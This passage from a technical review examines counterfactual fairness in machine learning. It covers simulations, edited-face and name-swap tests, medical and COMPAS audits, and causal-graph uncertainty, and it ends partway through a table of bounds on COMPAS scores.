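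A model that ignores everyone's characteristics can still fail the criteria. Bynum and colleagues simulated job applicants of different ages, with 500 records per dataset. When age-related circumstances had affected one of the qualifications in the opportunity set, no predictor passed, and they note that even a random one would fail. In a sample of 5,000 law students, a random predictor, an unaware model, a model with all the inputs and a model built to satisfy Kusner's criterion all failed when the opportunity set included the entrance test score. They conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing whatever produced the imbalance. That may be right about society, but a random predictor does not treat anyone differently because of race, so an auditor who wants to know what a model contributes needs another measure.

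Backtracking removes the need for modularity, but the analyst still needs the equations and the distribution of the background factors, along with a judgement about which changes in those factors are comparable. *Transporting the Past* (2026) treats that judgement as an optimal transport problem, in which the best explanation is the one that changes the background factors least. For one version of the problem, it proves that each optimal solution yields a single counterfactual instead of a range. The answer then depends on how the analyst measures distance between background factors, and the records do not determine which measure to use.

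## Experiments in which the counterfactual is known

A researcher who writes the structural equations can compute everyone's counterfactual features exactly. Similarly, a researcher who edits a photograph or rewrites a sentence has both versions and can run a model on each. These experiments let researchers check a measure or a fairness method against the right answer, which ordinary records never contain.

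### Simulated people

Zhou and colleagues built four artificial datasets to test their correction, which averages a model's predictions on a person's recorded and counterfactual features. In the simplest dataset, $A$ is 0 or 1 at random, $U$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ come from standard normal distributions, and

$$X = A + U, \qquad Y = X + U + \varepsilon.$$

A person with $A = 1$ and $U = 0.3$ has a recorded feature of 1.3, which would have been 0.3 with $A = 0$. The most accurate prediction is $2x - a$, because $x - a$ recovers $U$. This gives 1.6 for the recorded values and 0.6 for the counterfactual ones. The gap is 1 for everybody, so the most accurate predictor has a mean absolute total effect of 1. If half the people have $A = 1$, the corrected prediction for this person is the midpoint, 1.1, for both the recorded and the counterfactual values.

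The second dataset uses the cube of the feature, $Y = X^3 + U + \varepsilon$. Changing $A$ from 0 to 1 raises the expected outcome by $(U+1)^3 - U^3 = 3U^2 + 3U + 1$, which is 1 for someone with $U = 0$, 7 for someone with $U = 1$, and 4 on average. The other two datasets turn the same expressions into probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome, with $A$ shifting $X$ by 2 instead of 1.

Zhou and colleagues first gave every method the true counterfactuals and background factors. Three methods reached a total effect of zero: their own correction, Kusner's method, which predicts from $U$, and Zuo's, which predicts from $U$ and the average of the two versions of the features. An ordinary model was more accurate but unfair. The correction had the lowest error of the three fair methods, and Zhou and colleagues take this to confirm their theorem that no perfectly fair predictor can be more accurate than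 the correction.

The theorem holds under their assumptions, but it does not explain that ranking. The best prediction from $U$ alone is

$$E[Y \mid U = u] = P(A=1)\,E[Y \mid u, A=1] + P(A=0)\,E[Y \mid u, A=0],$$

which is the same weighted average that the correction computes. The average of the two versions of the features also depends only on $U$, so with unlimited data and flexible enough predictors all three methods would give identical predictions. The differences presumably come from how well each predictor learns from a limited sample. Zhou and colleagues mainly used predictors that average the outcomes of the most similar training records, and they found the same ranking with small neural networks.

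### The accuracy cost of perfect fairness

Their formula for the accuracy lost to perfect fairness follows from a short calculation. Among people with the same $U$, let the expected outcome be $m_1$ for those with $A = 1$ and $m_0$ for those with $A = 0$, and let $p$ be the share with $A = 1$. An unrestricted predictor can give each group its own expected outcome. A fair one has to give both groups the same number, and the best choice is $p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. This misses $m_1$ by $(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$ and $m_0$ by $p(m_1 - m_0)$, so the extra squared error is

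$$p(1-p)^2(m_1 - m_0)^2 + (1-p)p^2(m_1 - m_0)^2 = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)^2.$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of $A$, averaging over everyone gives $\mathrm{Var}(A)\,E_U[(m_1 - m_0)^2]$, the formula stated earlier.

With groups of equal size, perfect fairness adds $0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$ to the error in the first dataset. The noise alone causes an error of 1, so the total is 1.25. In the second dataset, the average of $(3U^2 + 3U + 1)^2$ is 43, so perfect fairness adds $0.25 \times 43 = 10.75$, for a total of 11.75. Because the effects are squared, the increase depends heavily on the people whom the attribute affects most.

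For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhou and colleagues measure error by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. The cost is then

$$I(A; Y \mid U),$$

the conditional mutual information between the attribute and the outcome. This is the amount by which learning $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $U$. Suppose people with a certain $U$ repay a loan with probability 0.6 if $A = 1$ and 0.4 if $A = 0$, and the groups are equal in size. The fair prediction is 0.5 for both. Its expected cross-entropy is 0.693, compared with 0.673 for the two separate predictions, so fairness costs 0.020. If the probabilities were equal, it would cost nothing.

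### Errors added on purpose

Next, Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the counterfactual features and to the background factors. As the errors grew, the total effect of all three fair methods tended to rise and their accuracy to fall, and fairness worsened more than accuracy did. When the errors averaged zero, the correction was the best of the three at every noise level.

When every estimate was wrong by the same small amount, the two methods that use $U$ as an input became fairer than the correction, although the correction was still the most accurate. This is expected because a constant error shifts a person's estimated $U$ equally in both worlds, so a predictor based on it still gives the same prediction in both. The correction applies the error only to the generated record, which is a different record in each world, so its predictions can differ.

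A mistake in the causal model is usually systematic too, but it may differ between the two worlds. The analyst who overlooked age in the tax example believed that being a local adds 0.25 to income. This analyst would infer a background factor of $0.9 - 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.15$ from Bob's income of 0.9, but 0.20 from the 0.7 he would have earned as an immigrant. A predictor that used the inferred factor would therefore treat Bob differently in the two worlds. The apparent advantage of these methods thus depends on the kind of error a researcher simulates.

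In another test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with the exact formula, such as $2x - a$, but kept the errors in the counterfactuals. The correction then tended to work better, which suggests that it had been failing partly because trained predictors are inaccurate on generated records. To address this, they propose adding each training record's generated counterfactual to the training data and giving both versions the person's recorded outcome.

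### Fitted networks as the source of truth

For a more realistic test than equations with one feature, Zhou and colleagues simulated law students, with sex as the protected attribute and first-year grades as the outcome. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few hidden factors and rebuilds the record from them, on data from real students. They then drew new hidden factors and a sex at random and generated both a male and a female version of each artificial student. The fairness methods received one version and estimated the other. The researchers used the true second version to compute the total effect, which they could not have done with the real students.

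The ordinary model again had the lowest error and the largest total effect. The correction, with the additional training records, was fairer and more accurate than the methods of Kusner and Zuo. Zhou and colleagues also mixed each method's predictions with the ordinary model's in varying proportions, to see how much accuracy a developer could gain by accepting some unfairness. At any given total effect, their method had the lowest error.

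A similar pattern appeared in an artificial version of the Adult census data, where one network served as the ground truth and a second estimated the counterfactuals. The two networks had largely the same design, except that only the first used people's outcomes to infer the hidden factors. An auditor of real records has no reason to expect the estimating network to match the process that produced the data so closely.

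Zuo and colleagues used the real Adult and Law School records and generated the counterfactuals with a fitted autoencoder. Sex was the protected attribute in both. For Adult, they assumed that sex affects education, occupation, type of employer, marital status, family relationship and working hours, but not age, race or native country. For Law School, they assumed that it affects earlier grades and test scores but not race. They trained each model on 80 per cent of the records, tested it on the rest and repeated this five times. The results below come from one of the two network designs they tried. They use the mean absolute version of the total effect, and the Law School error is the mean squared error.

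| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult total effect | Law School error | Law School total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 81.7% | 0.229 | 0.868 | 0.134 |
| Training on generated pairs of records | 80.5% | 0.185 | 0.878 | 0.176 |
| Training on recorded and generated records | 81.4% | 0.209 | 0.869 | 0.146 |
| Penalty for predictions that change | 79.1% | 0.082 | 0.870 | 0.099 |
| Non-descendants of sex only | 78.6% | 0 by construction | 0.878 | 0 by construction |
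| Zuo's method | 79.3% | 0.016 | 0.869 | 0.108 |

On Adult, Zuo's method removed 93 per cent of the total effect and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. On Law School, it removed only a fifth, and the penalty did slightly better. That ranking reversed when the generator used the other network design, with a total effect of 0.066 for Zuo's method and 0.104 for the penalty.

Training on generated pairs made the Law School model less fair than the ordinary one. Unfairness increased more with the other design, from 0.135 to 0.234. This is probably because the network also generated a new outcome for each counterfactual student, and that outcome could depend on sex, so a model trained on the pairs can learn the effect of sex. Zhou's version avoids this by keeping the recorded outcome.

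Zuo and colleagues also note that their method's total effect is almost the same for men and women, and conclude that the method treats the two groups alike. But on Law School the ordinary model's total effects are also nearly equal, at 0.135 for one sex and 0.134 for the other, so the similarity there can't be attributed to the method.

In these experiments, the same network supplied the counterfactuals for the fairness methods and for the test, so the table measures fairness in the world that the network models. The artificial students of Zhou and colleagues provide a stricter test, because a fairness method scores worse if it estimates the counterfactuals badly.

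### Comparing generated features with true ones

A low total effect is only indirect evidence that a generator works. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) compares the generated features directly with the true ones. The generator is a neural network that takes a person's record and produces the features the person would have had with a different protected attribute. A second network is trained to distinguish the recorded features from the generated ones, and the generator learns to make this difficult.

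They tested the generator on one fully simulated dataset and two partly simulated ones. For the partly simulated ones, they took students' sex, race and residence from law school records and generated grades and test scores from their own equations, using an S-shaped function in one dataset and a sine wave in the other. The table gives the mean squared difference between each pair of versions, scaled so that the difference between the recorded and true counterfactual features is 1.

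| Versions compared | Fully simulated | S-shaped equations | Sine equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded and true counterfactual | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recorded and generated | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| True counterfactual and generated | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Copying the recorded features would have given an error of 1 in the last row, so the generator did not simply copy them. Ma and colleagues conclude that it learned the counterfactuals.

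The equations made this easier than it would be with real people. In the fully simulated dataset, the feature that the attribute affects is

$$M = \beta_2 X + \beta_3 A + U_M,$$

where $X$ is a recorded feature that $A$ does not affect and $U_M$ is everything else about the person. The variance of $U_M$ is only 0.01, compared with 1 for $X$, so people with the same $X$ and $A$ are almost identical. Suppose $\beta_3 = 1$. A generator that ignored $U_M$ and predicted $M$ from $X$ and the changed attribute would have an error of 0.01. One that reversed everyone's $U_M$, as the second income equation did for locals, would be wrong by $2U_M$ for each person and have an error of $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. Both would beat the reported 0.14. The test shows that the generator learned how the attribute shifts the average, but it is a weak check on whether each person kept their own position within the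 group.

That position matters because it cannot be determined from records alone. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a single feature, their generator approaches one of two solutions, one that preserves people's ranks or one that reverses them. Training's starting values can determine which one it approaches. They therefore train ten generators and penalise the prediction model according to the one that makes it look most unfair. A more demanding test would give $U_M$ a large variance and report the error for individuals with unusually high or low values.

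Known equations also show what a wrong causal graph does to the total effect. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, give an example in which race, $A$, affects education, $X_1$, which affects salary, $Y$, which affects the type of car a person buys, $X_2$:

$$X_1 = A + U + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

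A model predicts salary as $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 + w_A A$. Changing race ($A$) from 0 to 1 raises both education ($X_1$) and the car variable ($X_2$) by 1, so the true total effect has size $|w_1 + w_2 + w_A|$. An analyst who thinks that cars influence salaries, instead of the reverse, will leave the car variable unchanged and compute $|w_1 + w_A|$. An analyst who misses the effect of race on education will leave both features unchanged and compute $|w_A|$.

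For an unaware model with $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$ and $w_A = 0$, the true value is 1. The first analyst gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. The second analyst's mistake is more likely when one group is small, because the records then contain little evidence of how race affects education in that group.

### Edited photographs

Many models take inputs that have no column for the protected attribute. A photograph of a face has no cell in which someone could replace "female" with "male", but software can edit the picture. Jung and colleagues created two test sets this way, CelebA-CF from celebrity portraits and LFW-CF from a collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild. The first tests classifiers that detect blond hair and the second tests classifiers that detect smiles. They built the sets as follows:

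1. They chose 720 portraits from the first collection and 632 from the second, with a balance of men and women and of positive and negative labels.
2. They gave each picture to InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, with a prompt such as "turn the woman into a man".
3. Five people judged whether each edit had changed features such as facial hair, jawline and brow correctly and left the rest of the face alone. The researchers discarded every pair with two or fewer favourable votes, which left 230 and 144 pairs.
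4. Five other people checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, the sex had changed correctly in 97 per cent of the first set and 99 per cent of the second. Blond hair, grey hair and smiles had stayed the same in 96 and 94 per cent on average.

The classifiers did not take sex as an input, but their predictions still switched. The table gives the switch rate and the largest gap between the sexes in the rates that equalized odds compares, both in per cent.

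| Training | CelebA switch rate | CelebA group gap | LFW switch rate | LFW group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 47.1 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Edited copies added | 4.7 | 44.7 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Penalty for different outputs | 2.5 | 51.0 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Two-stage method of Jung and colleagues | 4.4 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

The two-stage method starts with an ordinary classifier and averages its internal outputs for the original and edited versions of each training picture. A second classifier then learns to reproduce that average for both versions. Zhou's correction also replaces two different outputs with their average.

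Edited faces are only approximate counterfactuals, so Jung and colleagues also made a dataset in which the counterfactual is exact because every picture exists both with and without the protected attribute. They sorted small pictures of animals and vehicles into two classes and used grainy noise as the protected attribute, adding it to 20 per cent of one class and 80 per cent of the other. Pictures with grain usually had a change in contrast too, which had the same role as hair length in the portraits.

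Penalising the classifier for giving the two versions different outputs reduced the switch rate from 18 to 2 per cent, but the share of predictions that changed with the contrast rose from 21 to 41 per cent. The classifier had stopped using the grain and relied on the contrast instead.

In the same dataset, they tested what happens when some of the training counterfactuals are faulty. Half of the faulty ones were almost unchanged copies, and in the other half the class had changed along with the grain. With 60 per cent faulty pairs, the two-stage method's switch rate was 3.0 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent with perfect pairs, but the group gap rose from 7 to 15 percentage points. A developer who watched only the switch rate would have missed this harm.

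The face datasets are small, so a switch rate of 10.3 per cent measured on 230 pairs has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The filtering also removed 80 per cent of the edited men in the celebrity set but only 57 per cent of the edited women. About two thirds of the remaining pairs therefore start from a woman's face, and the overall switch rate mostly describes changes from woman to man. Reporting a separate rate for each direction would avoid this problem.

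Some switches may be caused by the editing software rather than by the change of sex. The software tended to remove makeup when it made a woman's face masculine, and the reviewers accepted this because rejecting those pictures would have discarded too many. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that other unintended biases of the software may remain after the filtering. One could estimate how many switches editing alone causes by having the software redraw each face without changing the sex and counting how often the prediction changes.

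The result also depends on which features the editor should change. Jung and colleagues lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 portraits, and the ordinary classifier changed its prediction in 15 per cent of cases, more often than when they changed the sex. Someone who thinks women wear their hair longer because of how society treats them would count hair length as a descendant of sex. On that view, the portraits edited to change sex leave out one of the main ways in which sex affects the prediction.

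### Swapped names and stated identities

With text, a researcher can write both the original and its counterfactual. Shukla (2025) introduces the idea in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* with a study by Moss-Racusin and colleagues. University faculty judged applications for a laboratory manager job that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer. The faculty were significantly more likely to favour John.

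Someone who has just judged John's application cannot judge Jennifer's identical one as if seeing it for the first time, so experiments with human judges tend to give each person one version and compare averages. A language model can judge each version without having seen the other, so a researcher can obtain both decisions from the same model. Each pair of decisions belongs in one cell of the counterfactual confusion matrix.

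Suppose a researcher submits 200 applications to a model twice, first under the name John and then under the name Jennifer. The model recommends an interview under both names for 110 applications, only under John for 10, only under Jennifer for 4 and under neither name for 76. The switch rate is $14/200$, or 7 per cent, and the average effect is $(10 - 4)/200$, or 3 percentage points in John's favour. The researcher needs no demographic records, having assigned the names. The same procedure works with pronouns or with a sentence that states the applicant's identity.

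The overall switch rate is the same whichever name counts as the original, but exchanging the names turns the 10 switches to negative into switches to positive. A researcher should therefore say which version is the original. The rate also depends on the applications. Decisions about strong and hopeless candidates will rarely switch, so the same model will have a higher rate on a set full of borderline cases.

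Language models often choose their words partly at random, which can produce switches that have nothing to do with the name. Suppose the model recommends an application with probability $p$ under John's name and $q$ under Jennifer's. Two independent runs, one for each name, disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Two runs under the same name disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ for John and $2q(1-q)$ for Jennifer. The average of these is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$, and subtracting it from the first expression leaves

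$$(p - q)^2.$$

If $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.6$, the decisions differ in 46 per cent of pairs, but they would differ in 45 per cent on average if the name stayed the same. The name adds only one percentage point to the switch rate, although Jennifer's chance of an interview is ten points lower. A researcher should run each version several times and compare the estimated probabilities, or at least report how often repeated runs on the same text give different decisions.

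Besides sex or ethnicity, a name can also suggest a person's age or social class, and the model may react to any of these. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single unusual name. Stating the identity outright avoids the ambiguity, but real applications may not contain such a sentence, and a model could react to it differently than to a name.

The larger limitation is that a swap, such as changing the caste on an exam paper, alters only the signal of identity. If Jennifer had been John all her life, she might have studied something else, earned more or had fewer gaps between jobs, and the rest of her application would be different. In the earlier version of the tax example, the fraud score was 1 minus income, plus 0.1 for immigrants. Changing the nationality in Bob's file but not his income of 0.9 raises his score by 0.1. The total effect for him is 0.3, because as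 an immigrant he would also have earned 0.2 less.

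## Audits on records that include the protected attribute

The true switch rate is unknown for real records, but an auditor who has everyone's protected attribute can repeat the audit with a different generator or causal graph and see which findings still hold. Researchers have done this with medical, court and census records.

### Smoking among heart surgery patients

Pinto and colleagues audited a model that predicts health complications after heart surgery. According to Pinto's thesis, the data cover 5,649 patients, of whom 418 had complications. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its eight inputs include time in intensive care, time in bypass, implant size and type of diabetes treatment. The developers chose a threshold that catches most complications, so the model also flags about half of the patients who recover without any.

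This audit uses smoking as a stand-in for a protected attribute. The hospital recorded it but the model does not receive it, so the set-up is the same as when an auditor with full records examines an unaware model. A positive prediction is a prediction of complications.

Pinto and colleagues ran two versions of the quantile generator on the same model. The original version could change any feature. The sex-balanced version used the correction described earlier, which first adds a copy of each patient with the sex switched.

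| | Original generator | Sex-balanced generator |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers made non-smokers: correct predictions of no complications that switch | 22.8% | 54.5% |
| Smokers made non-smokers: all predictions that switch | 14.6% | 28.8% |
| Smokers made non-smokers: typical change in score (RMSCD) | 0.058 | 0.090 |
| Non-smokers made smokers: correct predictions of complications that switch | 13.7% | 10.9% |
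| Non-smokers made smokers: all predictions that switch | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Under both generators, the model tends to associate non-smokers with complications, which is odd because smoking is a risk factor. The scores change little. With the sex-balanced generator, the typical change is only 9 percentage points, but 29 per cent of smokers' predictions switch, so the scores of many smokers must be close to the threshold.

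### Why the figure rose from 22.8 to 54.5 per cent

The added copies were meant to stop the generator from making smokers more like women, since 88 per cent of smokers in these data are men and 52 per cent of non-smokers are women. Each copy had new values for height, weight, body mass index, body surface area and creatinine level (a blood measure that depends partly on muscle), but kept everything else, including smoking status. Afterwards, smokers and non-smokers had the same average height.

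This explains why Pinto and colleagues changed the generator, but not fully why the rate rose. None of the five altered features is among the model's eight inputs. If every patient has one copy with the same eight inputs, smoking status and outcome, the distribution of each input among smokers and among non-smokers doesn't change, so matching by rank gives the same values as before. The rise presumably came from other steps that use several features together, such as the repeated tests on yes-or-no features or the filter that discards unlikely candidates.

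The published rates allow a rough check on both versions. Among patients who recovered without complications, the model flagged 47 per cent of smokers and 51 per cent of non-smokers. Smokers whom the generator has turned into non-smokers should be flagged about as often as real non-smokers with the same outcome, unless the two groups differ in ways that smoking does not cause. With the sex-balanced generator, 54.5 per cent of the correct predictions switch to positive and 1.2 per cent of the false alarms switch to negative, so the share flagged becomes

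$$0.528 \times 0.545 + 0.472 \times 0.988 = 0.75.$$

The same calculation for the original generator gives 0.57. Three quarters is far above the 51 per cent for real non-smokers. The counterfactual non-smokers are still mostly men, but this probably explains little of the excess, because a related model that Pinto trained on the same hospital data raised false alarms for 51 per cent of men and 52 per cent of women. The 54.5 per cent figure may therefore come more from unusual generated records than from how the model treats smokers. The generators do better when they turn non-smokers into smokers. The model flags these records 44 or 46 per cent of the time, close to the 47 per cent for real smokers.

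### The small gap in true positive rates

The model correctly identified 71.4 per cent of smokers who had complications and 74.6 per cent of non-smokers who did. Pinto and colleagues consider this 3.2 percentage point gap minor and present the switch rates as evidence of a bias that group measures can miss.

The figures do not conflict, because the true positive rates cover patients who had complications and the 54.5 per cent covers smokers who had none. Only 418 patients had complications, about a third of them smokers, so the gap between the true positive rates has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. The group measure closest to the 54.5 per cent is the true negative rate, which was 52.8 per cent for smokers and 49.0 per cent for non-smokers. That gap is also small, but it is in the same direction as the switches.

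The rate also depends on the model, as it should. With the sex-balanced generator, 55.3 per cent of smokers' negative predictions became positive for the random forest, compared with 17.5 per cent when Pinto trained a different type of model on the same data. Adding group fairness constraints to the second model reduced its rate only slightly, to 15.9 per cent.

Pinto and colleagues then tried to reduce the random forest's switches by adding counterfactual records to its training data. Adding all of them cut the switch rate from 54.5 to 43.1 per cent, but the share of smokers with complications whom the model identified also fell, from 71.4 to 66.4 per cent. When they added only a tenth of the records, chosen to be consistent with smoking being harmful, the switch rate fell to 40.6 per cent and the true positive rate rose slightly in both groups.

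### Sex in the same hospital data

In an audit of the hospital data by sex, the direction of the bias reversed when Pinto changed the generator. This audit used a version of the model trained on all the extracted features, because altering sex realistically would have barely changed the original eight inputs.

When every feature could change, 19.7 per cent of men's negative predictions became positive after the generator changed the men to women. The model seemed to associate women with complications. Pinto then allowed only body measurements and creatinine to change. Changing men to women turned 2.8 per cent of their negative predictions positive and 7.4 per cent of their positive predictions negative. Changing women to men turned 8.1 per cent of their negative predictions positive. In this test, the model seemed to associate men with complications instead.

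According to Pinto, the two generators gave opposite results because the unrestricted one also changed features that have little to do with sex. In these data 47 per cent of men smoke but only 10 per cent of women, so a male smoker's counterfactual would probably be a woman who does not smoke. Pinto argues that smoking should stay fixed, although it could be counted as a descendant of sex, like hair length in the edited portraits. Either way, an auditor who had used only one generator would have named one sex as disadvantaged without knowing that the other generator would have led to the opposite conclusion.

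### Heart disease

The other medical audit by Pinto and colleagues examines a model that detects coronary artery disease, with sex as the protected attribute. The records come from hospitals in the United States, Hungary and Switzerland. The audit compares the quantile generator with the neural network from FlipTest. Both could change only features that Pinto and colleagues considered plausibly related to sex, and both kept each patient's diagnosis fixed.

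| | Quantile generator | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Men made women: positive predictions that become negative | 54.0% | 31.7% |
| Men made women: negative predictions that become positive | 1.4% | 0% |
| Women made men: negative predictions that become positive | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| Women made men: positive predictions that become negative | 0% | 0% |

Under both generators, the model is less likely to detect disease in a patient presented as a woman. Of the men whose disease it detected, it would have missed 51 per cent if they had been presented as women, according to the quantile generator, and 22 per cent according to the network. The group measures show a gap in the same direction, as the model detected 87 per cent of cases in men and 73 per cent in women.

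The paper's main text lists sex among the recorded features but does not specify whether the model received it. If it did, some switches may come from the model's direct use of sex, and leaving sex out might remove them. Otherwise, all the switches come through other features. An auditor could check for direct use by changing only the recorded sex and counting the switches.

These results are based on few women. The paper reports a total of 581 patients, but its published rates do not fit that number. They fit 150 women, 55 of whom had the disease, and about 730 men. On that count, the 31.8 per cent is 34 of 107 women, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the 54.0 per cent is about 276 of 511 men.

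The shortage of women also makes the figure for men uncertain. The quantile generator gives a man with heart disease the values of women with heart disease. Each training set contained only about 44 such women, so each one accounts for more than 2 percentage points of rank.

Comparing the counterfactual women with real women again suggests that the larger figure is too high. The model detects the disease in 73 per cent of real women who have it, 68 per cent of the diseased men whom the network turned into women, and only 43 per cent of those whom the quantile generator did. The quantile generator moves numerical features separately, so it may have produced combinations of test results that few women have.

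Pinto and colleagues prefer their own generator, partly because the network always left one electrocardiogram reading unchanged, although that reading is reportedly a less reliable sign of risk in women. This is a fair criticism of the network, but it does not explain why the model misses the disease so much more often in generated women than in real ones.

### Resampling causal graphs

The medical audits compare two generators that use no causal graph. Valério and colleagues instead vary the graph and report how much the switch rates vary with it. With only ten variables there are about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible graphs, so they use a search algorithm to propose plausible ones:

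1. **Constraints.** The auditor specifies which arrows are impossible. For example, a person's prior convictions cannot cause their race.
2. **Resampling.** The computer draws a new training set of the same size at random from the original one, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. It repeats this, usually 100 times.
3. **Search.** For each resampled set, an algorithm called BOSS looks for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity. The data often leave the direction of some arrows open, in which case the method keeps every version that satisfies the constraints.
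4. **Equations.** For each graph, the method fits linear equations to the resampled data.
5. **Audit.** Each fitted model generates a counterfactual for everyone in the test set. The classifier's predictions then give one positive and one negative switch rate per graph.
6. **Interval.** The auditor reports the average rate and the range that contains 95 per cent of the graphs' rates.

They also compute a score from 0 to 1 for how much the graphs disagree about individual arrows. An arrow that appears in every graph or in none adds nothing to the score, and one that appears in half the graphs adds the most.

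Valério and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute $A$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They trained three classifiers without $A$. The table gives results for logistic regression, which classifies people using a weighted sum of their features. The rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive when $A$ changes from 0 to 1.

| Constraint | Average positive switch rate | 95% interval |
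|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| $A$ comes before both features | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| No arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| No arrow from $A$ to $X_2$ | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

Without constraints, the average of 20.5 per cent is misleading because it combines two different kinds of graph. $A$ came first in only 109 of the 327 graphs the method kept, or one third. In most of the others nothing descends from $A$, so changing it switches no predictions. A third of 57.9 per cent is about 19 per cent, close to the reported average. An auditor should therefore look at the distribution of rates across graphs, since the average may not be close to the rate in any of them.

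Forbidding the arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ gave a rate near zero with a narrow interval. The interval covers only graphs that satisfy the auditor's constraints, so a wrong constraint can produce a narrow interval around a wrong rate.

### Resampled graphs for COMPAS and Adult

The next audit used 6,150 court records from Broward County in Florida, the dataset behind the public debate about COMPAS. Valério and colleagues audited classifiers they had trained themselves, not the COMPAS score. The classifiers predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, without using race as an input. In the causal graph, they required race, age and sex to come before the criminal record and the current charge, and allowed no arrows among those three.

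| Classifier | White defendants made black: "will not reoffend" becomes "will reoffend" | Black defendants made white: "will reoffend" becomes "will not reoffend" |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

Valério and colleagues conclude that the method identifies the racial bias of these classifiers with high confidence. The switches indicate bias against black defendants in every row, but the intervals make the estimates look more precise than they are. An interval from 28.8 to 28.8 per cent cannot include the sampling error from testing a limited number of people. Even if all 1,230 defendants in the test set had counted towards this rate, that error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way.

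The intervals also depend on the assumptions that the equations are linear and that there are no hidden variables. When race is switched, a linear equation changes everyone's number of prior convictions by the same amount. If black defendants in the data have more convictions on average and the graph represents this as an effect of race, a black defendant with no convictions would have a negative number after being switched to white. Other equations could give a different switch rate with the same graph.

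For the Adult census data, the classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, without using sex. Valério and colleagues used only ten resampled sets. Without constraints, the share of men who would lose a high-income prediction if they were women had a wide interval for every classifier. With constraints that placed age, race, sex and native country before features such as education, occupation and marital status, this share rose and its interval narrowed. Valério and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

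But the constraints raised the disagreement score between the graphs from 0.50 to 0.67. The auditor had ruled out unrealistic arrows to which the algorithm assigned high confidence, and the remaining arrows had lower confidence. Disagreement about the graph and uncertainty about the switch rate can therefore move in opposite directions, because not every arrow affects the predictions.

Resampling with one algorithm also does not show what another algorithm would find. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three search algorithms to the Adult data and obtained substantially different graphs. One of them, FCI, left many arrows around race, sex, age and marital status unresolved. The paper warns against treating the absence of an identified path from race to salary as evidence that race has no influence.

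The choice of graph can greatly change the estimated effects. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, estimated the effect of gender on deaths among 299 heart failure patients. Using a graph developed with a medical expert, they estimated a direct effect of −6.9 per cent and an indirect effect of −4.5 per cent. Using a graph from FCI, they estimated +3.2 and +5.0 per cent. Most other features were consequences of gender in the expert's graph, but all but one of these were only correlated with gender in the FCI graph. The change of sign is weak evidence on its own, because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 percentage points. The study concerns actual deaths rather than a model's predictions, but an auditor would face the same choice of graph.

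### Bounds from many causal models

Even with one correct graph, many sets of equations can fit the same records. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim sample many complete causal models that fit the data and report the range of answers. They assume no particular form for the equations, but every recorded variable must have a limited number of values.

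This restriction makes the search manageable. If nationality and a decision each have two values, people can respond to a change of nationality in only four ways: approval either way, refusal either way, approval only as a local, or approval only as an immigrant. However complicated the background factors are, an analyst can replace them with these four types. For larger graphs, Rho and colleagues prove that a hidden factor needs no more than

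$$K = d + 1$$

states, where $d$ is the number of possible combinations of the recorded variables in its part of the graph. With four yes-or-no variables, $K = 2^4 + 1 = 17$.

The sampling is Bayesian, so it starts from assumed probabilities and updates them with the data. In each round the computer assigns every record a hidden state that could have produced it, finds equations that turn those states into the recorded values, and draws new probabilities for the states according to how often they occur. It then calculates the fairness measure from the resulting model. Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000 and reported the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the values. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

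An auditor cannot use the records to choose between causal models that fit them equally well, so the 95 per cent range depends partly on the starting probabilities. An auditor who wants limits that do not depend on these probabilities needs the smallest and largest possible values instead.

### The COMPAS bounds

Rho and colleagues applied the method to the actual COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. They compared African-American defendants with everyone else, people over 30 with younger people, and men with women. Except in the row for the spurious effect, the table gives bounds on the total effect, measured as the change in the probability of a high score, for people with the stated record.

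| Change | Defendants | 95% range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other race to African-American | all | 0 by assumption | 0 |
| Other race to African-American, spurious effect | all | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.04 |
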